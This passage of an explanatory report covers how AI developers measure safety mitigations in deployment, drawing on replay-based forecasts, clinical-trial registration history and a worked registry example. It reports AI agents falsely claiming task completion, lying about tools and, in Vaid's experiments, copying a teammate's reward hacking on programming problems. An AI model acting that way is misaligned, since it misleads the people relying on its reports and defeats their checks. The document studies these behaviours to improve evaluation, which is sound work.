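The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The model had already been released by then, so OpenAI couldn't have used the new forecasts to decide whether to release it. The original March forecasts didn't significantly support either of the first two hypotheses.

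After seeing the results, Williams and colleagues found two mistakes. One was a coding error in the forecasts from hard prompts. The other was a copying error that gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Both errors favored the simulation over the methods it was compared with. Fixing the coding error raised the p-value for the second hypothesis from 0.006 to 0.047, and they say this result should no longer count as confirmatory.

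They disclose all of this and publish the results from each stage, so readers can see how much the changes mattered. OpenAI's web summary calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts preregistered and doesn't mention the April update.

### Where the forecasts went wrong

A forecast could be wrong because the replay didn't copy the live system properly, or because people used the new model differently from the old one. To separate these two causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The model and the users were then the same as in real use, so any gap between the replayed and real results had to come from the replay.

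Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came from the replay. If the replay had copied the live system perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the replies and the software in the live product, and they have since fixed this. Using only the most recent conversations might reduce the rest of the error, though new features or a big news event could still change what people ask.

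Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files, websites and tools that keep changing. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. The researchers had a second model simulate the tools' responses for about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff used a coding agent. At first, a model shown a real session and a simulated one picked the wrong one as real only 11.6% of the time. When the researchers gave the simulating model the original session, the code as it stood at the time and examples of past responses, the error rate rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing.

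OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) tries to predict rarer failures by giving each query a continuous risk score and extrapolating from a small test to the much larger number of queries in deployment. Oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for the oversampling could also help.

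### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers don't have ChatGPT's traffic, so Sheahan and Carroll, who helped run the main study, tried the same method on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users got free access to older OpenAI models in return for sharing their chats. Sheahan and Carroll replayed about 100,000 of these conversations through five newer models and compared 19 failure rates with those in real use.

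The WildChat forecasts were better than one might expect from such old data. For the three models in the main study, they were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT traffic. They also correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Sheahan and Carroll report that the six categories most closely linked to agent work, such as lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished a task, had raw errors about 37 times as large as the other categories. But their average error for all the misalignment categories, most of which are in that group of six, is only 3.6, so a few extreme ratios probably account for much of the 37-fold figure. WildChat is still a poor guide to agents, because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of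 a single greeting.

Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misalignment only from 3.6 to 4.0, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty. The larger increase makes sense because a grader that can't see a model's doubts can hardly tell that the model is hiding them.

### From a forecast to an effect

These studies forecast how often a model will misbehave, but don't estimate the effect of any single mitigation. GPT-5.4 differs from GPT-5.2 in its training data, abilities and safety training, so a change in the rate of hateful replies can't be attributed to any one of them.

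The forecasts may also leave out some of the product's safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimates from a replay that about 0.056% of the model's replies would break the company's harassment policy. That figure is for the model alone, and OpenAI expects a lower rate in use because other safeguards act on the replies. If the replay were accurate, subtracting the live rate from the replayed rate would give the combined effect of those safeguards, but the card reports that its estimates are biased, sometimes significantly.

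A company could adapt the method by replaying the same conversations through one model with and without a filter. Some of the replay's errors would then cancel out. For example, if the replay made every kind of failure look half as common as it is, the filter's measured relative effect would still be correct. The measured effect would be wrong if the replay mostly missed the failures that the filter can't catch.

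### Developers' figures for named mitigations

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that a safety update had cut bad replies in live use by 65% to 80%, one of the few such estimates a developer has published. The figures come from a before-and-after comparison with the version of GPT-5 released on 15 August, and the announcement gives no sample sizes or margins of error. Over the same weeks, OpenAI also expanded access to crisis hotlines, added reminders to take breaks, and sent some sensitive conversations to other models. It was already testing that routing by late September, according to a company statement quoted by Willison.

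The measured effect also depends on the baseline. According to the technology news site DIGIT, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sent 120 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs to GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o. GPT-5 gave 63 harmful replies and GPT-4o gave 52. With so few prompts, the difference could easily be chance. But if the August GPT-5 model really was that much worse, and the same was true in live traffic, a 65% cut from its rate of harmful replies would be a cut of about 58% from GPT-4o's rate.

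In the clinicians' direct comparison with GPT-4o, undesired replies fell by between 39% (for mental health) and 52% (for self-harm), but two clinicians rating the same reply agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.

No independent test of the live figures is known, and outsiders would need access to OpenAI's traffic to run one. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* found that chatbot conversations had reportedly worsened symptoms for 0.013% of patients with a psychosis diagnosis at one US medical centre. It described this as converging with OpenAI's estimate that 0.01% of messages show signs of psychosis or mania. But the first figure is a share of patients and the second is a share of messages, so their similarity is little evidence for either.

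Outsiders can test later models on fixed prompts. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) put the campaign group's questions to three OpenAI models. On self-harm, GPT-5 gave harmful replies 12% of the time, GPT-5.1 44% and GPT-5.2 29%. The researchers used OpenAI's developer interface, without ChatGPT's other safeguards, so the results don't contradict OpenAI's figures. Most of the researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, a competing mental-health chatbot.

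Stamatis and colleagues also checked 20,000 real conversations with the chatbot Ash. Ash has a classifier that looks for signs of suicide risk or self-harm and shows a banner with crisis resources. Clinicians found 80 conversations in which the classifier had missed such signs. In 77 of them, the chatbot had offered crisis resources anyway.

The paper's reported failure rate of 0.38% is the three remaining cases divided by the 800 conversations that an automatic judge had flagged, but clinicians found no risk in 264 of those. Dividing by the 80 cases that the classifier missed gives 3.8%. There may be other misses, because the clinicians read only flagged conversations. All three known misses came from September and none from December. However, a conversation counted as flagged in September if the judge flagged it in just one of four runs, while December required at least three, so the improvement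 may only reflect a less thorough search.

The audit had no control group, so it can't show how much harm the classifier prevents. Slingshot AI could find out by replaying the conversations without the classifier.

OpenAI reports in the GPT-5.6 system card that the model's cybersecurity safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models. Like a count of alerts, this figure doesn't measure how much of the blocked activity would have caused harm. OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards also hinder harmless users.

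In May 2026 OpenAI introduced safety summaries, short notes that carry warning signs from one ChatGPT conversation into later ones. On hard internal tests with GPT-5.5 Instant, it reported that safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. It gave no figure for live use. The summaries would suit a staged release because OpenAI could switch them on for randomly chosen groups of users a few weeks apart without changing the model.

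## What registration has achieved in other fields

A company that measures its mitigations in live use can still choose to publish only the results it likes. Drug companies and academics have had the same freedom, and for more than two decades regulators, journals and research funders have tried to limit it by asking researchers to put studies on record before the results are known. These efforts include four practices that address different problems, though people often call them all "registration".

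| Practice | How it works | Problem it addresses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete registry | Researchers list every study when it begins, and it stays on the list whatever the result | Missing studies | The list may show that a study exists but not what it found |
| Preregistration, ideally with a detailed pre-analysis plan | Researchers record their hypotheses and methods before they see the data | Choices made after seeing the data | They may depart from the plan or never publish |
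| Registered report | A journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish before anyone knows the results | Journals' preference for positive results | It covers only the studies that researchers submit this way |
| Compulsory reporting | A law or funder sets a deadline for making the results public | Results that stay private | Researchers may ignore the deadline |

One scheme can combine several of these. ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's registry, opened in 2000 and now has over half a million entries, according to Vaccaro. Each entry names the outcomes the researchers plan to measure, so it is also a short preregistration. The nudge units' internal records combined a complete registry with the results of every trial.

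All four practices can reduce inflation, but none addresses context shift. A fully registered and published drug trial in healthy 40-year-olds might still be a poor guide for 80-year-olds who take five other medicines.

### Antidepressants in journals and in regulators' files

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps something close to a complete registry of drug trials. A company seeking approval for a drug must report the results of all its mid- and late-stage trials, and the agency receives the plans before those trials begin. Comparing the FDA's files with the journals therefore shows which results were never published.

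Turner and colleagues made this comparison for 12 antidepressants in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008). The files contained 74 trials with 12,564 patients:

| FDA's judgment of the trial | Published in line with that judgment | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable (36 trials) | 3 | 11 | 22 |

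Of the 51 published antidepressant trials, 48 (94%) appeared positive. The FDA's files covered 74 trials, including 23 that were never published, and only 51% of the 74 were positive. The average effect was 32% larger in the journals than in the files, and the difference ranged from 11% to 69% for individual drugs. A list of the trials alone would have alerted doctors to the 23 unpublished ones, but not to the 11 that the journals presented too favourably.

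Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. Companies had published all 15 positive trials and openly published seven of the 15 negative ones (47%, compared with 11% for the older drugs). The inflation fell from 0.10 to 0.05 on a scale like Cohen's *d*. Relative to the drugs' effects, it fell less, from 32% to about 21%, because the newer drugs had smaller effects.

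The paper's list of trials provides a clue to the role of registration. Eight of the 15 negative trials had a number in a public registry and seven had none:

| Negative trials of newer drugs | Published openly | Published only in a favourable pooled analysis | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a registry number (8) | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Without one (7) | 1 | 0 | 6 |

This difference may mostly reflect decisions about one product, because five of the six unpublished trials tested the same drug, vilazodone. A registry also can't prevent the kind of reanalysis used in the pooled article. Neither of the two trials had found a significant effect, but the published article combined them, used a different method for patients who dropped out, and reported the resulting significant effect in its abstract. When Turner and colleagues combined the main results from the FDA's files, the effect was not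 significant.

They think new rules played a major part in the improvement. But antidepressants had also attracted lawsuits and heavy criticism, and companies might have become more open even without the rules.

### Large heart trials before and after 2000

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked at 55 trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government funder, supported all of the trials, each costing more than $500,000 a year. Researchers nearly always publish trials this large, so missing studies are unlikely to affect the comparison much.

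Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, two (8%) did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

The later trials also suggest how registration could have caused the drop. Twelve of the 25 found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular outcome other than their main one. If researchers had been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the data, about half of the later trials could have reported a success, close to the rate before 2000.

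Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations. Placebo use was similar in the earlier and later trials, at 60% and 64%, so tougher comparisons don't explain the change. Industry involvement was common in the later trials and would be expected to favor positive results. But ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which leaves less for a new treatment to add, and the funder had become more directly involved in running trials. Kaplan and Irvin say their study can't establish that registration caused the change.

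The kind of outcome measured also changed. In their list, roughly half of the earlier trials measured markers such as blood pressure or artery width, which treatments can often shift more easily than they can prevent deaths, compared with only about four of the 25 later trials. This change explains at most some of the drop, because among trials that measured deaths, heart attacks and similar events, the number with a benefit fell from about seven of 14 to one of 21.

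A success rate of 8% is also low for large trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* examined 120 very large trials from across medicine, and 33 of them (28%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome.

### Switched outcomes

Registering an outcome limits researchers' choices only if they report that outcome, and many don't. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, a review, describes a 2009 study in which the published main outcome differed from the registered one in 46 of 147 trials (31%). In a 2017 study of cancer trials, the figure was 39 of 216 (18%). A review of 27 such studies found a median of 31%.

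Researchers seldom explain why they dropped an outcome, though they may have a good reason, such as a broken measuring device. *An investigation of discrepancies in outcome reporting and selective reporting bias* compared the protocols and reports of 42 studies that tracked health measures before and after a new policy or treatment. Of 388 outcomes, 132 were in the protocol but missing from the report, and another 55 appeared only in the report. The researchers gave a reason for only 28% of all the discrepancies.

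These counts don't show how much the changes inflated the effects. More worryingly, the same review of outcome reporting cites a 2024 study of stroke trials, which found that researchers tended to leave out negative findings and add positive ones.

Secondary outcomes change more often than main ones. In *Consistency Between Clinical Trial Registry Entries and Journal Publications in Transfusion Medicine*, secondary outcomes differed between the registry and the journal in 30 of 45 trials, and main outcomes in eight. The rules on which patients could join differed in 31, which makes context shift harder to judge because a reader who doesn't know who took part can't tell which patients the result applies to.

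### P-hacking and pre-analysis plans

P-hacking, or adjusting an analysis until a result becomes significant, is easy when a study has several outcomes. Suppose researchers measure five unrelated outcomes in a trial of a useless drug. Each has a 5% chance of showing a significant difference, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. With twenty outcomes, the chance is 64%. If a plan names one main outcome in advance and the researchers keep to it, the chance stays at 5%.

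In *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of p-hacking in 15,992 test results from 314 economics articles on randomised trials in 15 leading journals. For 83 of these articles, the researchers had registered the trial before it ended, and 44 of those 83 also had a pre-analysis plan.

Their main method, a caliper test, checks for an excess of results just above the significance threshold, like the one in the nudge journals. Near the threshold, results from preregistered trials were 2 percentage points less likely to be significant than results from other trials, a gap that chance could easily explain. Among preregistered trials, results from those that also had a plan were about 10 points less likely to be significant than results from those without one. There was no such gap around the looser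 10% threshold.

Brodeur and colleagues also used Andrews and Kasy's method to estimate how much more likely a significant result was to be published than a non-significant one:

| Trials | Articles | Advantage of significant results |
|---|---|---|
| Not preregistered | 231 | 1.67 times |
| Preregistered without a plan | 39 | 2.09 times |
| Preregistered with a plan | 44 | 1.38 times |

Registration alone may do little, because a registration can be vague. Some researchers registered only "health outcomes", for example, which left them free to pick almost any health measure later. About a third of the results in the preregistered articles were for outcomes that the registration hadn't mentioned.

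The evidence that plans help is weaker than the table suggests. Registering without a plan can hardly make researchers p-hack more, so the figure of 2.09 probably partly reflects chance or the kind of researcher who does this. The gap between 2.09 and 1.38 may have similar causes. In the caliper test, trials with a plan didn't differ significantly from trials with no preregistration. Brodeur and colleagues hadn't included the analysis of plans in their own preregistration, and they describe it as exploratory. They add that the benefit might not last if journals made plans compulsory.

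Randomised trials in economics also have less p-hacking than other kinds of economic research, so a plan has less to prevent. Plans might help more in fields where p-hacking is more common.

### Registered reports

Journals can't favour positive results if they accept a study before the results exist, as they do with registered reports. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The data supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

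The 96% figure would be suspicious even without a comparison. If every hypothesis is true and studies have 80% power, only 80% will find a significant effect. To reach 96% honestly, psychologists would need to test almost only true hypotheses, with far more power than they usually have.

It is less clear how much of the gap the format itself explains. Researchers may choose registered reports to test risky ideas or retest findings they doubt, and such studies would produce fewer positive results in any format. Scheel and colleagues say only that less publication bias and fewer false positives are a plausible part of the explanation.

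Parapsychology, the study of claimed abilities such as telepathy, used a form of registered report long before mainstream psychology. Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, cite research showing that these reports contained fewer significant results than ordinary articles in the field. If telepathy doesn't exist, as most scientists believe, the true effect is zero in both formats, so the difference is more likely to come from how researchers analysed and published their studies than from which topics they chose.

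### Testing whether registration causes the difference

Turner and colleagues compared two records of the same trials, so differences between trials can't explain the inflation they found. The evidence that registration reduces inflation is less direct, because none of the comparisons above between registered and unregistered studies assigned registration at random.

Researchers who register their studies often do other things differently. *Registration and reporting characteristics of trials investigating exercise therapy* reviewed 94 trials of exercise after knee replacement. The 13 registered in advance had more patients and longer follow-up, and more often took place at several hospitals. Better-run trials like these might report smaller effects even without registration. In economics, articles in the five most prestigious journals were about 25 percentage points more likely to describe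 preregistered trials.

*Brain Association Studies in 2024* makes a somewhat fairer comparison. It covers 515 studies that looked for links between brain measurements and psychological traits. Of the 26 preregistered studies, 21 (81%) found at least one significant link, compared with 475 of the other 489 (97%). The two groups had similar sample sizes, so sample size doesn't explain the difference. But three of the preregistered studies repeated earlier work, and none of the others did. If those three were among the five that found no significant link, the rate for new preregistered studies would be 21 of 23 (91%), and most of the gap would disappear.

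Other recent evidence is less encouraging. *The Uptake of Preregistration* found that preregistered studies in sports science supported their hypotheses less often than other studies, but the difference, though statistically significant, was negligible in size. More than two-thirds of the preregistered studies contained a hypothesis that was not in the registration. Brodeur and colleagues also mention an unpublished study of medical journals, which found that the pattern of results near the significance threshold didn't change when the journals began to require registration.

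The evidence is therefore consistent with a real benefit, especially from registered reports and detailed plans, but its size is uncertain. A research funder could measure it by requiring detailed plans from a random half of the teams it supports and comparing the effects the two halves report.

### A retracted paper on replication

A claim of preregistration is weak evidence if nobody checks it. Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues (2024) argued in *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* that 16 effects replicated better than those in earlier research. They linked this to rigorous practices, including large samples and preregistration. Their co-author Brian Nosek runs the Center for Open Science and is a prominent advocate of preregistration.

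Other teams often fail to get the same result when they repeat a published study. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), a large replication project, measured success in 13 ways. The success rate ranged from 29% to 75% depending on the measure, with a median of 49%.

Two critics, Bak-Coleman and Devezer, examined the project's records in *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*. They found that the team had originally planned to test whether merely studying an effect makes it shrink. The preregistered analyses didn't support this, and the article reported most of them only in its supplement. It focused instead on replicability, using measures and analyses that the team hadn't preregistered, although the article said they were preregistered.

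The journal retracted the article in 2024 after an investigation of more than seven months. The retraction notice, quoted by Jessica (2024), in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, lists four concerns:

- The article misstated the hypotheses that the study was designed to test.
- The team hadn't preregistered the analyses behind the main claim.
- They had chosen outcomes and analyses with knowledge of the data.
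- They had reported the data and analyses incompletely.

Jessica, a computer scientist who reviewed the article for the investigation, looked for preregistrations of the pilot studies and found only a few. Before publication, reviewers had asked for more detail about the pilots.

The retraction removes one piece of evidence that rigorous practices make results more reliable, but it doesn't show that they fail to do so. The critics could make their case because the team had put its plans and files online, but nobody compared these with the article until after the journal had published it.

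### Completeness, detail, enforcement and checking

Voluntary registration leaves most studies out. Researchers registered about 10% of the sports science articles, 5% of the brain studies and 14% of the knee trials in advance. With so many studies missing, nobody can do for these fields what DellaVigna and Linos did for the nudge units, which was to calculate the average effect across everything researchers had tried.

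Detail matters because a vague registration fits almost any result. In the economics trials, significant results had a 1.38-fold advantage when the preregistration discussed statistical power and a 1.77-fold advantage when it didn't. But researchers who discuss power may simply be more careful, and the caliper test showed no clear difference.

Registration rules work better when breaking them has consequences. Few researchers used ClinicalTrials.gov at first. In 2004, a group of leading medical editors announced that their journals would publish only trials registered in advance. Registrations rose by 73% over five months the following year, according to Turner and colleagues. But many journals that support the policy still publish trials registered late or not at all.

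The law has had less force. Congress passed an act in 2007 that requires certain trials to report their results, but it effectively applied only to trials with results due after January 2018. According to Turner and colleagues, the government had left more than $5 billion in possible fines uncollected. The FDA does send warnings, including noncompliance letters to Duchesnay and Addex in October 2026, as Russo (2026) reported in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*.

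Compliance can be high where a regulator has asked for a particular study. *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results*, a news report from the professional society RAPS, says that for nearly nine in ten drugs, companies had completed the follow-up studies the FDA assigned at approval. They had published the vast majority of the results. These companies already have a product on the market and a continuing relationship with the regulator, so they have more to lose than an academic who abandons a disappointing trial.

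Someone also has to compare the record with what researchers publish. The FDA doesn't publicly track who has reported results under the 2007 act, so a group at the University of Oxford does, and lists overdue trials by sponsor on its website, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*. Checking for switched outcomes takes more work, because a person has to read both the registration and the article. Journals are well placed to do this before publication, when researchers can still restore a missing outcome or explain why they dropped it.

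## Registering a trial of an AI mitigation

Readers can check a published effect against the original plan only if researchers recorded the plan before they knew the results. Registration forms from medicine and psychology need some changes because an AI trial depends on things that a drug trial doesn't. For example, the provider may withdraw the model being tested, and the grader is often a language model too.

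Vaccaro's preregistration template for experiments on AI agents covers most of these points. A mitigation trial needs a few additions, mainly a control arm, a forecast of the effect in deployment and a deadline for the results.

### What to record, and when

1. Open the entry when the trial begins. The team posts it on a site that records the date, and confirms that it hasn't collected the main data yet. The entry stays on the list even if the team abandons the trial.
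2. Describe the pilot work. This means how many versions of the mitigation and the prompts the team tried, on which models, and whether the results shaped the plan.
3. Fix the system. The team gives the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the randomness setting, and the limits on reply length and retries. Providers sometimes change a model without changing its name, so the team should also note when it used the model and keep all inputs and outputs.
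4. Fix the comparison. The team describes the control arm and the test prompts, gives the grader's version and instructions, and decides how to count refusals, empty replies and cases where graders disagree.
5. Choose one main outcome, an analysis, and the smallest effect that matters. That is the smallest benefit that would justify the mitigation's cost, including the harmless requests it blocks.
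6. Predict the effect in deployment, with a range.
7. Log every later change with its date, the reason, and whether the team had seen any results by then.
8. Report the result by a set date, whatever it is.

A plan can include choices that depend on early results, as long as the team writes the rule first. In one of Vaccaro's examples, researchers commit to switching to harder questions from a backup set if a model gets more than 90% of the pilot questions right.

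The trial's result could go into a standard record like the one in *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), which is based on a review of 52 papers and interviews with 12 people who run or rely on AI evaluations. The framework covers preregistration and pilot runs, but the cards contain mainly what evaluators usually publish, while plans and pilot runs go in separate registries that a card can link to. A registry of mitigation trials could be one of these, so that readers could trace a published figure to the plan behind it.

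### A complete entry

Suppose some people use a company's chatbot to write scam messages. The company has built a filter that reads each conversation and blocks requests for such messages. It tests the filter on stored conversations to see which harmful replies would have been stopped.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Opened | 11 January 2027. The team has not collected any of the main data. |
| Mitigation | Scam filter, version 8 |
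| Pilot work | The team tried eight versions on the same 100 scam requests. Without a filter, the model wrote a scam message for 30 of them. The versions blocked between 9 and 18 of those 30, and version 8 did best (18, or 60%). |
| System | Model build 4.1.7 with the live product's instructions (full text attached), default randomness, one reply per prompt, no retries |
| Control arm | The same replies with the filter off |
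| Main test | 1,500 new scam requests from the same source as the pilot requests |
| Live sample | The last reply in each of 250,000 conversations, drawn at random from those of 1–14 February 2027. The filter runs on stored copies, so users see no change. |
| What counts as a failure | A scam message that someone could send as it stands. An automatic grader flags candidates (version and instructions attached) and two people check each one. Empty replies count as safe. |
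| Main outcome | Share of failures in the live sample that the filter would have blocked |
| Smallest effect that matters | 25% |
| Decision rule | Release the filter if the whole 95% confidence interval is above 25%. Drop this version if the whole interval is below 25%. Otherwise, sample another 250,000 conversations, once. |
| Limit on side effects | The filter may block at most 0.5% of 5,000 harmless requests. |
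| Other outcomes | Share of failures blocked in the main test; separate results for single messages and long conversations |
| Forecast | 50% in the main test. 45% in the live sample, with an 80% chance that the result is between 30% and 60%. About 125 live failures. |
| Results due | 31 March 2027 |
| Changes | 20 January, before any main results: the provider withdrew the grader, so the team switched to its successor. The two graders agreed on 97 of the 100 pilot replies. |

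The team forecast less than the pilot's 60% because version 8 was the best of eight, and luck had probably raised its score. The sample is large enough for the decision. If there are 125 live failures and the filter blocks 45% of them, the confidence interval will run from about 36% to 54%, well above the smallest effect that matters.

### When the result disappoints

On 31 March the team reports:

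| | Failures without the filter | Blocked by the filter | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 30 | 18 | 60% |
| Main test | 440 | 220 | 50% |
| Live sample | 100 | 15 | 15% |

The confidence interval for the live sample runs from 8% to 22%, so the company drops this version under its rule. The filter did stay within its limit on side effects, blocking 21 of the 5,000 harmless requests (0.42%).

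The registry entry lets a reader see that the team chose the live result as its main outcome before knowing any of the main results. Without it, the company could have waited for the results and then chosen whether to announce that its filter stops 60% of scam messages or 50%, since both figures came from real tests.

A reader can also see why the effect shrank. The pilot and the main test used the same kind of prompts, so the fall from 60% to 50% is an estimate of inflation. (The main test has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the inflation could be anywhere from 5 to 15 points.) The further fall from 50% to 15% is an estimate of context shift. The team had promised separate results for two kinds of request, and these explain most of the shift:

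| | Blocked in the main test | Blocked in the live sample |
|---|---|---|
| Single messages | 214 of 380 (56%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| Long conversations | 6 of 60 (10%) | 8 of 88 (9%) |

The filter worked about as well on each kind as it had in the test. But long conversations produced 88% of the failures in the live sample, compared with 14% in the test. Because the team had chosen this breakdown in advance, readers needn't suspect that it tried many breakdowns and picked one that explained away the result.

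From this result, the team knows that version 9 has to handle long conversations, and it can open a new entry for that version. The team's forecast was badly wrong, so readers should give less weight to its next one. Another company whose product accepts only single messages might still want to test version 8. Anyone who later calculates the average effect of such filters can include this result.

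### How far practice has come

Gringras describes preregistration as "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. Reuel and colleagues assembled public records for 635 benchmarks, and the field for a link to a preregistration was empty in every one. They gathered most of the data automatically from existing databases, which may not list every preregistration. The records were also sparse in general, and the median benchmark had only 10.7% of its fields filled in.

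Some AI organizations do preregister. OpenAI preregistered forecasts of how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in use. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, reports that the UK AI Security Institute said in 2024 that it uses preregistration to speed up its evaluations while maintaining their quality. That is some evidence against the common worry that writing a plan slows a team down.

Gringras also preregistered the study of scaffolds and safety scores. Registration didn't prevent departures from the plan, but a public log lets readers take them into account. The plan named a language model as the grader for refusals, but an earlier version of the paper identified refusals by keywords. Gringras later went back to the registered grader and found that the keyword method would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. The log lists nine departures, four of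 which Gringras has since resolved. Those that remain include a configuration error that limited scaffolded replies to half the registered length. In a separately registered follow-up, Gringras had planned to use new questions but reused some from the main study, and didn't run the registered tests.

The largest recent example is *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), which reports 17 preregistered experiments on whether AI agents copy a teammate's cheating on programming problems. Before each experiment, Vaid fixed the sample size, the main outcome, the comparisons and the analysis code, and gave a predicted range for each hypothesis. Vaid also recorded the date and reason for any later change.

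Several of the experiments tested mitigations, some of which failed. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, the number of agents that cheated fell from 54 to 18 of 84. When an honest agent instead left a note in the team's shared record, 78 of 84 cheated, compared with 81 without the note. A researcher free to choose which results to report could have published only the first.

Another experiment shows how much a mitigation's apparent success can depend on the choice of main outcome. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheating solutions, which looks nearly perfect. But each of these solutions stayed in the shared record, nearly always labeled as rejected, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw one then cheated too.

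Vaid stored the plans in the project's own repository and has promised to release them when the article is published, so readers can't yet compare the plans with the article. A date in a researcher's own repository is also weaker evidence of when a plan was written than a date from an outside registry, because whoever controls a repository can usually rewrite its history.

### Reporting duties in California and the European Union

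Two sets of rules already require AI companies to report on safety, but neither creates a registry of trials. One is California's SB 53, signed on 29 September 2025, which applies to developers of the most advanced models. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes it as the first state law aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of such models. *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, explains that developers must publish both a framework for managing catastrophic risks and reports that summarise each model's abilities, risk assessment results, any outside evaluations, and the mitigations in place.

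Large developers also have to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. According to the California Legislature's digest of the bill, these summaries can be submitted confidentially and are exempt from the state's public records law. Companies that break the rules can face civil penalties (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

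A company could meet these duties without disclosing most of its mitigation trials. It writes the public report after it knows the results, and it doesn't have to list a trial at the start or publish the plan. If it tested five filters and released one, readers might never hear of the other four. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) calls the law foundational but limited, and asks whether regulation centred on disclosure is enough for catastrophic risk.

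Carro and colleagues explain that companies that sign the European Union's code of practice must run state-of-the-art evaluations relevant to the risk in question and use independent sources of information when designing them. This could improve the tests, but it doesn't produce a list of every trial begun. Carro and colleagues suggest that regulators such as the European Commission's AI Office, where two of the paper's co-authors work, could adopt a standard for reporting plans in advance.

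Either set of rules could come much closer to a registry with a small added requirement that companies state in each report how many mitigation trials they have begun since the previous report, and the main result of each trial.

### Scher's case against a registry

The researcher Aaron Scher concluded in *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* that a registry for AI safety experiments probably wasn't worth creating. Scher still saw benefits in one, because researchers would waste less time repeating failed experiments, and automated researchers might one day use thousands of negative results to forecast how AI systems will behave.

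A registry needs support from most of the relevant researchers, and Scher doubted that they would give it. Writing up a failure takes time, and few people will do it for a venue that their colleagues don't respect. Someone competent also has to check the work. A registry could even make research less varied if researchers followed each other's plans, though Scher thought it might equally stop everyone from trying the same bad idea. As an easier alternative, Scher suggested that respected researchers publicly argue for publishing negative results.

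These objections apply to a scheme in which a journal reviews plans from the whole field and guarantees publication. A registry of mitigation trials could be much simpler. A company's safety team can record its own trials, as the two nudge units did, without asking anyone else to join, and adding a row to a table takes far less time than writing a paper. Nobody has to review a trial before it is listed, because readers can see its sample size and control arm and judge for themselves.

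Scher's doubt about support is harder to answer, because most studies in other fields have gone unregistered when registration was voluntary. A company that expects bad results also has the least reason to register.

### Cheap experiments and loss of exploration

Some economists doubt that registration makes sense when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that such experiments need registration more, because their low cost makes selective reporting easier. She compares them to reviews of published studies, which are also easy to rerun with different rules and which researchers now widely agree should be registered. This is a good argument that cheap experiments need some safeguard against selective reporting, but it doesn't show how well registration works as one. The evidence from economics suggests that a vague entry might do very little to prevent it.

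Others worry that registration will lead to fewer discoveries, because some of the most interesting findings about language models came from people trying things without a plan. Vaccaro answers that researchers can still explore and publish what they find, as long as they label it exploratory. They can then register a second experiment to confirm it.

Engineers may also test hundreds of small changes to a filter each week, too many to register individually. Carro and colleagues suggest deciding in advance which tests will track progress during development and which the team will run only on the finished system. Only the tests on the finished system would need their own entries, and the pilot field would cover the rest.

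A single registered test is also somewhat arbitrary, because another team could reasonably have chosen a different model or different prompts. Vaccaro suggests researchers can register a set of versions of the test, along with a rule for combining the results. For a mitigation, the most cautious rule would be to report the worst result in the set.

### Fast model turnover

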